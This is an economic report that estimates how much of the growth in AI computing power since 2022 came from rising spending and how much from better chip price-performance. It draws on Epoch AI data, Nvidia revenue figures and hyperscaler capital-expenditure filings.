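The measured rate of progress can depend on the number format because designers periodically add circuits for narrower formats, giving those formats a one-time jump in performance that others miss. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimated from limited data that specialised 16-bit circuits ran roughly ten times as fast as 32-bit arithmetic. A 2019 analysis by Asya Bergal, which Epoch AI summarised in its 2022 study, found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 4.4 years in 32-bit arithmetic, every 3.0 years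 in 16-bit and every 1.8 years for combined multiply-add operations in 16-bit. But Bergal had data on few chips, and Epoch AI found almost the same doubling time for 91 GPUs in 16-bit arithmetic (2.30 years) as for its full sample in 32-bit. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, also found similar trends in the two formats, with further gains from specialised circuits and formats. A 32-bit chart such as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) leaves out those further gains, according to its notes.

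A chip reaches its peak rate in any format only if it always has the next numbers ready to process. Often it doesn't, because it has to fetch data from memory and exchange results with other chips, and its arithmetic circuits sit idle while they wait. Epoch AI found that memory capacity doubled about every 4 years and memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, every 4.1 years, while computational performance doubled every 2.3 years. On that evidence, a trend in peak operations would overstate progress on work that depends heavily on memory.

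AI agents depend heavily on memory. An agent calls its model many times during a task, and each call includes the task's history so far. To avoid processing that history again, the system stores the intermediate results. SemiAnalysis explains that long conversations strain a chip's fast memory, which forces the system to move stored results to slower memory. The system also has to send each request to a machine that already holds the right results or transfer them between machines.

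*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index to capture these limits. Inference means running a trained model. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has a stored history of 262,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) and adds about 1,000 new ones. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to Epoch AI's chip-sales data and found the 4.6-fold growth in inference capacity mentioned earlier, compared with 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit computing power.

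According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the calculation compares all AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 with all those sold by a year earlier. The 90% interval for growth in agentic capacity is 4.2-fold to 5.1-fold. Blackwell chips make up about 73% of agentic capacity but only 50% of peak computing power. In Li's model, one GB300 has the capacity of eight H200s on agentic workloads.

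The result of the H100 comparison varies threefold depending on the measure. The table uses $43,000 for the GB300 and $26,000 for both the H100 and the H200, because Epoch AI prices those two as one product. If the H200 sold for more than the H100, the GB300's advantage in the last row would be larger.

| Measure | Performance of the GB300 (older chip = 1) | Price-performance of the GB300 (older chip = 1) |
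|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit operations, against H100 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| TPP, against H100 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Modelled agentic inference, against H200 | 8 | 4.8 |

The last row is a modeled estimate, and a chip may deliver less in practice. When Epoch AI checked the index on the open-weight model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half of the predicted throughput. If the H200 fell short by the same proportion, the eightfold ratio would hold, but if it fell short by less, the ratio would be smaller. The index also doesn't account for the maturity of each chip's software or how efficiently a particular model runs on it.

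Results on a different benchmark also indicate that peak operations understate the gain from Blackwell on agentic work. NVIDIA reports that a GB300 system served up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s when running the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on AA-AgentPerf, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. NVIDIA has an interest in the result, and "up to" suggests a favourable case. The figure is also per megawatt, so it doesn't show the gain per dollar, and the test's requests average about 27,000 tokens, a tenth of the history that Li assumes.

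The 4.6-fold growth figure is also too high for splitting compute growth into spending and price-performance, because it describes the installed stock and the identity applies to additions. According to the Russian report, chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier. Blackwell already accounted for 60% of spending in that earlier quarter, so the base included part of the jump in performance. Measured by peak 8-bit rate, additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year. The ratio of 3.3 to 2.5 suggests that price-performance improved about 1.3 times as much on the index as on peak operations, well short of the factor of 1.8 that the stock figures imply. The comparison is rough, since 3.3 covers a single year and 2.5 is an average since 2024.

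Rubin's effect on computing power per dollar will depend on its price and on how computing power is measured. In Li's model, a VR200 chip from Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform has about 2.2 times the agentic inference capacity of a GB300. Nvidia advertises 50 × 10^15 4-bit operations per second for Rubin, which implies about 3.3 times the GB300's TPP. With the GB300 at $43,000, Rubin would improve agentic capacity per dollar only if it cost less than about $95,000, and TPP per dollar only if it cost less than about $143,000. For TPP per dollar to keep growing 49% a year over the year and a half after the GB300's first sales, a Rubin chip would have to sell for about $79,000 or less.

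## Combining sales and prices: the split year by year

The quarterly table behind Epoch AI's purchase-weighted series has all the data needed to apply the identity for additions, but Epoch AI does not divide the growth between spending and price-performance. The sums, growth factors and log shares in this section are this report's calculations from Epoch AI's figures. By these calculations, spending accounted for about 85% of the growth in additions between 2023 and 2024, 43% between 2024 and 2025, and 65% over the two years together.

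### The calculation

Epoch AI measures chip performance in TPP and states each chip's performance per dollar relative to an H100 at its late-2025 price of $26,000. Multiplying the dollars spent on a chip by this ratio gives the computing power bought, in "H100 billions". One H100 billion is the computing power that $1 billion would buy in H100s at that price, or about 38,500 H100s. The calculation for the fourth quarter of 2024, when Blackwell first appears, is as follows.

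| Chip | Spending (billion 2025 dollars) | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Computing power (H100 billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 4.02 | 0.32 | 1.29 |
| H100/H200 | 19.62 | 0.90 | 17.66 |
| GB200 | 7.70 | 1.72 | 13.24 |
| Trainium2 | 0.78 | 4.26 | 3.32 |
| TPU v6e | 0.73 | 5.72 | 4.18 |
| Other | 5.68 | 1.75 | 9.94 |
| Total | 38.53 | 1.29 | 49.63 |

The average in the bottom row is 49.63 divided by 38.53. Repeating the calculation for all 12 quarters and adding up the results by year gives these totals.

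| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending (billion 2025 dollars) | 38.9 | 120.3 | 196.0 |
| Additions (H100 billions) | 34.3 | 130.6 | 406.9 |
| Price-performance (H100 = 1) | 0.88 | 1.09 | 2.08 |

Dividing each year by an earlier one gives the growth factors, and their logarithms give the shares.

| | Additions | Spending | Price-performance | Spending's log share | Price-performance's log share |
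|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | ×3.8 | ×3.1 | ×1.23 | 85% | 15% |
| 2024 to 2025 | ×3.1 | ×1.6 | ×1.91 | 43% | 57% |
| 2023 to 2025 | ×11.9 | ×5.0 | ×2.35 | 65% | 35% |

The price-performance factors match the 23% and 91% gains Epoch AI reports for the two years, which is a check on the addition.

Compute additions grew at a similar pace in both years, but for different reasons. In 2024 buyers mostly bought more of a chip they were already buying, with the H100 and H200 accounting for $49 billion of the $81 billion rise in spending. In 2025 buyers shifted to Blackwell. Spending on it rose by $122 billion while spending on the H100 and H200 fell by $59 billion, and total spending rose by $76 billion.

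Spending and cheaper computing power contributed fairly equally to the growth in AI compute in 2025. Spending grew 1.63-fold and price-performance improved 1.91-fold, so the true shares would be equal if the price-performance figure were about 17% too high.

### The installed stock

The split looks different for the accumulated stock of chips. The figures below include all chips sold since the start of 2023 and assume none have been retired.

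| | Stock | Cumulative spending | Average price-performance of the stock | Spending's log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During 2024 | ×4.8 | ×4.1 | ×1.17 | 90% |
| During 2025 | ×3.5 | ×2.2 | ×1.55 | 65% |

Spending explains 65% of the growth in the stock of AI compute in 2025 but only 43% of the growth in annual additions, though both figures are based on the same purchases. They differ because cumulative spending rises with every purchase, even when annual budgets are flat. Buyers had spent $159 billion by the end of 2024, including $120 billion that year. If they had spent another $120 billion in 2025, cumulative spending would still have grown 1.76-fold. Spending's log share would then have been 61% for growth in the stock and zero for growth in additions.

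Improvements in price-performance also raise the average for the whole stock slowly. Chips bought in 2025 averaged 2.08 on Epoch AI's scale, but the whole stock averaged only 1.61 at the end of that year, because buyers had spent 45% of the money in earlier years, when price-performance was about half as high. The stock figures show how the world came to have so much computing power, but the split of additions to the stock is more useful for judging whether growth can continue, because it distinguishes a rising budget from one that stays the same.

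Leaving out chips sold before 2023 distorts the 2024 figures but matters little for 2025. Including the chips sold in 2022 lowers spending's share of the stock's growth in 2025 from 65% to about 63%.

### Sensitivity tests

The main calculation depends on several choices, each of which could reasonably have been different. The table gives spending's log share of the growth in additions under each alternative.

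| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 | 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main calculation | 85% | 43% | 65% |
| Nominal dollars | 87% | 45% | 68% |
| GB300 counted at its 8-bit rate | 85% | 49% | 69% |
| H100 price constant at $26,000 | 88% | 44% | 68% |
| TPU v6e and Trainium2 at twice the price | 86% | 47% | 68% |
| All four changes together | 92% | 59% | 78% |
| 18% more Blackwell chips for the same revenue | 83% | 40% | 63% |

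Using nominal dollars moves inflation, about 2.8% a year, from price-performance to spending.

The GB300 test removes the increase in the chip's TPP that comes from its unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic. It affects only 2025, when the GB300 went on sale.

The H100 test concerns a price that nobody outside Nvidia knows well. You et al. estimate that the average was $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023 and $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025. Because these ranges overlap, the price may not have fallen. Jensen Huang's disclosure that Nvidia had earned $100 billion from 4 million Hopper chips implies an average of $25,000 over the whole period. If the price was lower in 2023, the same revenue came from more chips, so additions started from a higher base and grew more slowly.

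Valuing Google's and Amazon's chips closer to a market price raises measured spending in 2025 more than in 2024 because purchases of both were growing quickly.

The last row instead raises Blackwell sales to match Huang's count. If his count and Epoch AI's revenue figure are both right, the chips were cheaper than Epoch AI assumes, and price-performance improved more in 2025 than the main calculation shows.

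In every row, spending accounts for over four fifths of the growth from 2023 to 2024 and over three fifths of the growth across both years. The finding that price-performance contributed more than spending in 2025 is weaker, because the first four changes together reverse it, although no single change does.

The late entry of AMD, Huawei and Amazon into the data also affects the 2024 figures. Without these companies, compute additions grew about 3.1-fold that year and spending grew about 2.7-fold, which puts spending's share at 89%. This calculation uses quantities and prices for AMD and Huawei from Epoch AI's January data.

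### Release-date trends and end dates

The trend in chips' cost-effectiveness by release date is a poor substitute for the purchase-weighted average in this split. In a May 2026 article, Epoch AI used the rule of thumb that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective a year. Multiplying that 1.3-fold gain by the 1.63-fold rise in spending in 2025 gives 2.1-fold growth in compute additions, but measured growth was 3.1-fold in TPP and 2.7-fold in H100e. The rule leaves out the gain from buyers' rapid move to Blackwell.

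Applying the 30% rule to total additions and assigning the remainder to spending gives spending a share of about 77% for 2025, instead of 43%. With the 49% trend that Epoch AI fitted to purchases, the same method gives 65% for 2025 and 68% for the two years together. The two-year figure is close to the main calculation's 65%, but almost all of the difference between the years disappears when the trend is constant.

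Calendar years are also an arbitrary choice. The next table compares each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier.

| Year ending | Additions | Spending | Price-performance | Spending's log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | ×6.1 | ×5.9 | ×1.03 | 98% |
| Second quarter of 2024 | ×4.0 | ×3.5 | ×1.13 | 91% |
| Third quarter of 2024 | ×3.2 | ×2.7 | ×1.19 | 85% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | ×3.6 | ×2.5 | ×1.44 | 71% |
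| First quarter of 2025 | ×3.2 | ×1.9 | ×1.70 | 54% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | ×3.2 | ×1.6 | ×2.01 | 40% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | ×3.4 | ×1.6 | ×2.19 | 37% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | ×2.8 | ×1.6 | ×1.81 | 43% |

Spending's share of the growth in compute additions fell from nearly all to little more than a third in 18 months. Over the same period, annual growth in additions settled at around threefold, because better price-performance made up for slower growth in spending. By the end of 2025, price-performance was contributing much less. Between the third and fourth quarters it rose only 2.5% while spending rose 18%, so spending accounted for 87% of that quarter's growth.

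The starting quarter matters as much. Spending's share is 75% from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, because buyers spent under $4 billion in that first quarter and the period includes the whole surge that followed. Starting from the last quarter of 2023 lowers the share to 59%.

### Back to 2022

For 2022, only Nvidia's data are usable, and they omit January. Between the second and fourth quarters of that year, Nvidia's chip sales rose only from about 71,000 to 77,000 H100e, and spending on them hardly changed. Sales grew steeply during 2023, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022.

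Only Nvidia's figures allow a rough comparison of all of 2022 with 2023. If the incomplete first quarter is scaled up by half, Nvidia's additions of computing power grew about 3.7-fold and spending on its chips grew about 3.1-fold, in nominal dollars and with the H100 at $30,000 in both years. Spending then accounts for 86% of the growth in log terms, or a few points less after adjusting for inflation. Using the January data's H100 price of $25,000 would lower the share to 76%. The higher price is the better choice because You and colleagues assumed prices of about $30,000 when they converted Nvidia's 2022 and 2023 revenue into chips.

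Combining this estimate with the main calculation gives a rough split for the whole period since 2022. The computing power added in 2025 was about 45 times that added in 2022. Spending rose about 16-fold and price-performance about 2.8-fold, so a little over 70% of the growth came from spending. The estimate for the earliest part of the period covers only Nvidia, though its chips supplied most of the computing power sold in those years.

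### Forward to 2026

Epoch AI's price-performance series stops at the end of 2025, so a split for 2026 relies on Nvidia's revenue and several assumptions, which makes it much rougher than the figures above.

NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending on 25 October 2026, 2.1 times the $51.2 billion of the same quarter a year earlier (NVIDIA, 2025). These figures include networking, which had been growing faster than chips. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* put the earlier quarter's compute revenue at $43.0 billion, up 56% in a year, and its networking revenue at $8.2 billion, up 162%. If networking grew by 162% again, compute revenue would have roughly doubled. Spending on NVIDIA's chips thus grew between 2.0-fold and 2.1-fold.

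Estimating price-performance requires a guess about which chips this money bought. The new Vera Rubin platform brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, or about a fifth of data-centre revenue. If the other four fifths went on GB300s at their 2025 price, the average dollar spent on Nvidia's chips bought between 1.16 and 1.34 times as much TPP as in the third quarter of 2025, depending on the price of a Rubin chip. The lower figure assumes a price of $143,000, at which a Rubin chip would offer no more TPP per dollar than a GB300. The higher figure assumes $79,000, which would keep price-performance on its 49% trend.

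Nvidia's additions would then have grown between 2.3-fold and 2.8-fold that year, with spending accounting for roughly 70% to 84% of the growth. Epoch AI's estimate for the whole market since 2024, 2.5-fold a year measured in H100e, falls within that range for additions. If Nvidia was still selling many GB200s, price-performance improved less and spending's share was higher.

A comparison over nine months gives a lower spending share, about 70% under the same assumptions about chips and prices, because the base period includes more H100s and H20s. NVIDIA reported $89.0 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter ending in July 2026, up 18% on the quarter before. That puts revenue from February to October 2026 at about $272 billion, compared with the $131.4 billion that You and colleagues list for the same months of 2025.

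Google's purchases also suggest that spending drove the growth in computing power. At the price and performance of the v7 in Epoch AI's January data, the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 would have cost about $10 billion, compared with $3.6 billion a year earlier. Spending would have grown 2.8-fold while computing power grew 2.5-fold, so spending's log share of the growth would be above 100%. This estimate could be far off if Google was buying newer TPUs that offered more computing power per dollar than the v7.

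This suggests that spending's share rose again in 2026 after its low point in 2025. How far it rose depends on the price of Rubin and on how quickly buyers switch to it.

### More chips and better chips

The growth in additions can also be split, without using prices, into growth in the number of chips sold and growth in the computing power of the average chip. Spending is the number of chips multiplied by their average price, so this split can be combined with the one between spending and computing power per dollar. The growth in additions is then the growth in the number of chips, times the growth in their average price, times the growth in computing power per dollar.

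The table covers only Nvidia and Google, whose sales the January data includes for both 2023 and 2024. It uses H100e and nominal dollars, with Epoch AI's later H100 prices for each year. The 2025 comparison stops in September because the final quarter is incomplete. Log shares are in brackets and may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| | 2023 to 2024 | January–September 2024 to January–September 2025 |
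|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | ×2.6 (84%) | ×1.3 (21%) |
| Average price of a chip | ×1.07 (6%) | ×1.3 (23%) |
| Price-performance | ×1.13 (11%) | ×1.9 (56%) |
| Additions | ×3.1 | ×3.1 |

Most of the growth in 2024 came from buying more chips. In 2025, about a fifth did, and about half of the extra spending went to paying more for each chip, as the average price rose from about $16,400 to $21,300.

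The number of chips sold had stopped growing. Nvidia and Google together sold about 1.8 million in the last quarter of 2024 and about the same number in the third quarter of 2025, with little change in between. Over the same period, the computing power of the chips they sold each quarter more than doubled, from 1.5 million to 3.2 million H100e.

The result depends heavily on what counts as one chip, however. A Blackwell chip contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, while the H100 and H20 contain one each. (Huang's original figure of 6 million Blackwell sales counted dies.) Between the first nine months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, the number of Nvidia chips sold rose 1.25-fold and the number of dies about twofold, while their total computing power rose 2.9-fold. The increase in number therefore explains 21% of the growth if we count chips and 67% if we count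 dies. Much of the improvement in the average Nvidia chip in 2025 came from putting more silicon in each package.

The split between spending and price-performance doesn't have this problem, because a dollar spent on a two-die chip counts the same as a dollar spent on two one-die chips. But the flat chip counts make supply harder to judge. A quarterly total that stays at 1.8 million while demand is strong could mean that manufacturers were short of capacity or that they were using it to make larger chips.

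### Accounting and cause

These shares divide the growth arithmetically, but how much of it better chips caused depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises for each 1% fall in price. At an elasticity of 1, buyers spend all of the saving on more computing power, so total spending stays the same. Above 1, total spending rises as computing power gets cheaper, and below 1 it falls. If the elasticity is constant and sellers can supply everything buyers want, the share of growth caused by better price-performance equals the log share of price-performance multiplied by the elasticity.

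| Assumed elasticity of demand | Growth from 2023 to 2024 caused by price-performance | Growth from 2024 to 2025 caused by price-performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 29% |
| 1 | 15% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 23% | 86% |

These elasticities are illustrations, not estimates, but the conclusion for 2024 is firm. Price-performance improved so little that year that it cannot have caused most of the growth unless demand was extraordinarily sensitive to price. Something else, most obviously the rush into AI after ChatGPT, made buyers want more computing power at any given price. The split for 2025 is much less certain, because price-performance could have caused anything from under a third of the growth to nearly all of it.

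The assumption that sellers can meet demand fails during shortages. When the supply of chips is temporarily fixed, higher demand raises prices instead of quantities. If Nvidia charged 10% more for the same chips, spending would rise 10%, price-performance would fall 9%, and the amount of computing power added would not change. The accounts would show more spending and worse value, although the change came from buyers competing for the same chips.

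Many reports described a shortage of H100s in 2023, which may have raised their price. Epoch AI's price for that year is $4,000 higher than its price for 2025. If the whole difference was a shortage premium, the premium came to about $3.8 billion, or a tenth of all chip spending in 2023. It would also make later gains in price-performance look larger, since part of the gain came from the shortage ending. SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia was selling H100s for $20,000 to $23,000 by September 2024, after price cuts (cited in You et al.).

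Supply was tight again in 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% that year, and linked the rise to purchases of computing power by Anthropic and OpenAI. When the price and quantity of something rise together, demand must have grown for reasons other than price. This is evidence that cheaper chips were not the main cause of the growth in spending in 2026, though a rental price covers more than the chip.

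Sale prices have been slower to respond. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has absorbed higher component costs to honour orders at the prices already agreed, and plans new pricing in its 2028 fiscal year, which begins around the end of January 2027. NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* quotes its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, describing demand as "far exceeding supply". If Nvidia raises prices while supply is short, the measured share of compute growth that came from spending will go up, although some of that spending will have bought no additional computing power.

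Spending can also improve price-performance. Large orders give chip designers the money and incentive to release new generations quickly, and they make it worthwhile for Google and Amazon to design their own chips. The earlier spending boom helped justify developing the products behind the 91% gain in 2025. Separating these effects would require evidence of what buyers planned to spend and why they changed their plans, which sales and price data don't include.

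## Evidence from company accounts: hyperscaler capital expenditure

US-listed companies must report every quarter how much they paid for property and equipment. These figures are a useful check on the spending part of compute growth, because estimates of chip spending depend on judgements about prices and product mix. But capital expenditure covers much more than AI. It also includes ordinary servers, offices and, in Amazon's case, warehouses, robots and satellites.

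### The record in the filings

Epoch AI compiled a capex series for the five hyperscalers from their filings with the US securities regulator. The series adds the cash each company paid for property and equipment to the value of the assets it obtained through new finance leases. A finance lease is close to buying on credit, since the company uses a server or building for most of the asset's life and pays in instalments. Epoch AI leaves out operating leases, which are more like ordinary rent, so its series understates the capacity the companies have added.

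Hyperscaler capital expenditure grew 72% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, according to the fitted trend, with a 90% interval of 66% to 78%. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* rounds this to 70% a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It puts the 2025 total near half a trillion dollars and projects $770 billion for 2026 if the trend holds. Working back from that projection at the trend rate gives about $450 billion for 2025. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, which leaves out Oracle, reports a 66% rise, from $251 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025.

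Epoch AI used the companies' filings because they define capex differently when talking to investors. Alphabet and Oracle count only cash purchases. Microsoft adds new finance leases and equipment it has received but not yet paid for, while Meta adds the principal it repays on existing finance leases.

These definitions can greatly change the growth rate. Microsoft's own measure of capex rose 30% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to $45.2 billion. Its cash purchases doubled over the same period, from $19.4 billion to $39.4 billion, according to Sawalka's *How Will Oracle's Heavy AI Spending Shape the Stock's Cash Flow Trend?* Microsoft attributed the difference to the delay between receiving equipment and paying for it, and to a smaller share of finance leases, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026).

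### Capex in 2026

Growth in 2026 has been at least as fast as the trend. The figures for the first four companies below come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026), except for Microsoft's growth rate, which is the 30% given above. Oracle's figures are from Sawalka and cover June to August, the first quarter of its fiscal 2027.

| | Capex in the latest quarter (billion dollars) | Change from a year earlier | Forecast for 2026 (billion dollars) |
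|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | +118% | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | +114% | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | +30% | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | +80% | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 28.5 | +235% | 90–95 (fiscal 2027) |

The first four companies together spent $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* reports a Financial Times count of $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Almost all of the difference between the $210 billion and $207 billion totals comes from Amazon, for which Fitzgerald includes finance leases.

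Cash purchases have grown even faster. The Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* puts them at $496.7 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up 93% from $257.4 billion.

Forecasts also rose during the year. The four companies' plans added up to a little over $640 billion in January, by Fitzgerald's count, and to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October. Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion that month because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Oracle's capex was $55.7 billion in fiscal 2026, according to *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more* (Stan, 2026), and the average of that and its fiscal 2027 forecast is about $74 billion. Adding that average would put the five companies at around $800 billion for 2026, slightly above the $770 billion that Epoch AI's trend projected. To reach that total,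 the companies still have to spend more in the fourth quarter than in any previous quarter.

For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will likely spend a trillion dollars combined unless the industry deliberately slows down.

### Why capex grew more slowly than chip spending

Between 2023 and 2025 the trend in hyperscaler capex rose about threefold, while worldwide spending on AI chips rose 5.3-fold in nominal dollars. Chip spending grew faster mainly because AI started as a small part of total capex.

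Nvidia's compute revenue from all its customers was only $11.3 billion in fiscal 2023, which was mostly calendar 2022. The five hyperscalers' capex was about $35 billion in the spring quarter of 2023 alone, judging by the trend. Most of it must therefore have gone on things other than Nvidia hardware, such as ordinary servers, buildings and warehouses. At Amazon, for example, the cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for only 44% of capex over the past ten years, according to Fitzgerald.

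When one part of a budget grows much faster than the rest, growth in the total depends on that part's share of the budget. Suppose a company spends $100 billion in the first year, including $10 billion on AI. AI spending then grows 2.5-fold a year and all other spending grows 10% a year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI capex (billion dollars) | 10 | 25 | 62.5 | 156.3 | 390.6 |
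| Other capex (billion dollars) | 90 | 99 | 108.9 | 119.8 | 131.8 |
| Total (billion dollars) | 100 | 124 | 171.4 | 276.0 | 522.4 |
| AI share | 10% | 20% | 36% | 57% | 75% |
| Growth of the total | | ×1.24 | ×1.38 | ×1.61 | ×1.89 |

Total capex grows by the average of the two parts' growth factors, weighted by each part's share of the total the year before. For the second year that is 10% × 2.5 + 90% × 1.1, or 1.24. By the fourth year, AI capex has grown almost 16-fold and total capex less than threefold. Growth in total capex also seems to speed up every year, although each part grows at a constant rate.

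In Microsoft's latest quarter, about 75% of capex went on short-lived assets such as CPUs and GPUs, up from about half in the same quarter a year earlier, according to 财联社. Applying these shares to total capex gives $34 billion for short-lived assets, up from $17 billion, and $11 billion for everything else, down from $17 billion. Spending on short-lived assets nearly doubled while total capex rose 30%.

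Part of that shift may be due to accounting. BTW Media reports that from its fiscal 2027, which began in July 2026, Microsoft assumes its data centres last 25 years instead of 15. A lease on a building generally counts as a finance lease only if it covers most of the building's life, so with a longer assumed life some leases would become operating leases and drop out of capex. Reported capex on buildings would then fall even if Microsoft used just as many.

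In 2025, capex at the four largest companies rose 66% and worldwide chip spending rose about 68% in nominal terms. Nearly all of the difference in their growth since 2023 comes from 2024, when chip spending tripled.

### What the companies disclose about AI's share

None of the five companies reports what share of its capital expenditure goes to AI. Epoch AI looked for this figure in Microsoft's filings and found only broad categories of assets. The companies still disclose enough to set loose limits on the share.

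Amazon (2026) reported that its purchases of property and equipment, after sales and incentives, rose by $94.8 billion in the year to September 2026, and that the increase "primarily reflects investments in artificial intelligence". Its cash-flow figures imply total purchases of about $211 billion. If "primarily" means more than half of the increase, AI accounted for at least 22% of the total. This is a very low lower bound, because it leaves out all the AI spending Amazon was already doing the year before.

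AWS spent $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion in capital expenditure in the third quarter, or 65%, which is a rough ceiling on the share that went to AI computing. (Fitzgerald gives 73%, which doesn't match those two amounts.) Much of the rest has little to do with AI computing. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) lists robots and satellites among the things Amazon's budget pays for. But the retail business may buy some AI hardware too, and AWS also buys ordinary servers, so the true share could be above or below 65%.

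Alphabet said that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, and 35% on data centres. Technical infrastructure made up "the vast majority" of its capex.

Microsoft's balance sheet has a similar split. Epoch AI found that the company's physical assets, valued at purchase price, grew by $68 billion in the second half of 2025. IT equipment contributed 57% of the increase and buildings 39%. These figures are net of retired equipment, which is mostly servers, so IT equipment made up more than 57% of Microsoft's purchases.

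Computing equipment makes up about 60% to 75% of recent capex at Microsoft and Alphabet, and data-centre buildings make up most of the rest. None of these figures separates AI servers from ordinary ones.

### Where a dollar of data-centre spending goes

Estimating how many chips capex bought requires knowing what a data centre costs. Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated that one gigawatt (GW) of AI data-centre capacity costs about $35 billion, based on racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) breaks down this estimate.

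| Item | Cents of each dollar |
|---|---|
| GPUs | 39 |
| Networking (switches, cables, connectors) | 13 |
| CPUs | 3 |
| Storage | 1 to 1.5 |
| Electrical and mechanical systems | just under 33 |
| Everything else | about 11 |

The electrical and mechanical systems include generators and turbines (6 cents of every dollar), transformers (5 cents) and backup power supplies (4 cents). Cooling accounts for about 4 cents. Bernstein also calculates that Nvidia's gross profit accounts for about 29 cents. That is nearly as much as all the electrical and mechanical equipment, so a change in Nvidia's pricing could affect the cost of a data centre as much as a large change in construction costs.

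Other estimates range widely. S&P Global (2026) gives $25 billion to $30 billion per GW for a data centre that runs models for users, as of September 2025. Nvidia's figure is $50 billion to $60 billion, which Bernstein thinks refers to future chips. Epoch AI uses $38 billion, made up of $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for the building, land and power connections.

Some of this spread comes from differences in what people count as a gigawatt. Epoch AI's $38 billion is per GW of IT power capacity. The figure is about $30 billion per GW of total site capacity, which also covers cooling and other overheads. In 2025, Epoch AI quoted $44 billion per GW of server power. IT power is 1.14 times server power because it includes networking and other equipment, so that figure equals $38.6 billion per GW of IT power. Most of the apparent fall from $44 billion to $38 billion therefore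 comes from the change of unit.

Epoch AI uses the same cost per watt for every year and every type of chip, because it found that chip prices per watt have barely changed. If that holds for the rest of the data centre, a dollar of AI capex buys roughly the same power capacity each year, and any gain in computing power per dollar comes from chips that do more operations per watt. Construction costs per operation would then fall along with chip costs. This makes it less likely that buildings and power equipment are slowing improvements in the price-performance of whole data centres, though the cost model is simplified.

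Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) lists Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin as the most expensive site it covers, at over $100 billion when complete. The site's planned computing power is about 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), so everything on the site would cost $20,000 or a little more per H100e, less than the price of an H100 alone in 2025.

Servers wear out or become obsolete long before buildings do, so Epoch AI assigns 24% of the cost of servers and networking to each year of use, but 13% of the cost of the facility. At those rates, the $26 billion for servers and networking and the $12 billion for the facility become annual costs of about $6.2 billion and $1.6 billion. Servers and networking therefore make up 68% of the initial cost but 80% of the annual capital cost. When growth stops, replacing chips will take a larger share of the budget than it does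 now.

### An estimate of AI's share

These costs allow an estimate of AI capex from chip spending. Bernstein puts GPUs at 39% of the total. In Epoch AI's cost model, servers and networking make up 68%. If GPUs are 72% of that, as they are in an H100 server, chips account for almost 50% of the total.

Oracle (2026) said in September that it had delivered more than 300,000 GPUs to AI customers since the end of May. If these were GB300s at $43,000 each, they cost about $13 billion, or 45% of Oracle's capex for the quarter. This is a rough estimate because Oracle doesn't say which GPUs they were, and customers supply some of the hardware in its data centres.

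The estimate also depends on the hyperscalers' share of chip purchases. Epoch AI estimates that the five companies owned 63% of the world's AI computing power in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% in the last quarter of 2025. The table uses 63% for 2023, the midpoint of 67% for 2024 and 71% for 2025. Capex for earlier years is projected back from the 2025 total of about $450 billion, assuming growth of 72% a year.

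| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide spending on AI chips (billion nominal dollars) | 37 | 117 | 196 |
| The five companies' part of it (billion dollars) | 23 | 78 | 139 |
| Their total capex (billion dollars) | 150 | 260 | 450 |
| AI share of capex if chips are 50% of AI capex | 31% | 60% | 62% |
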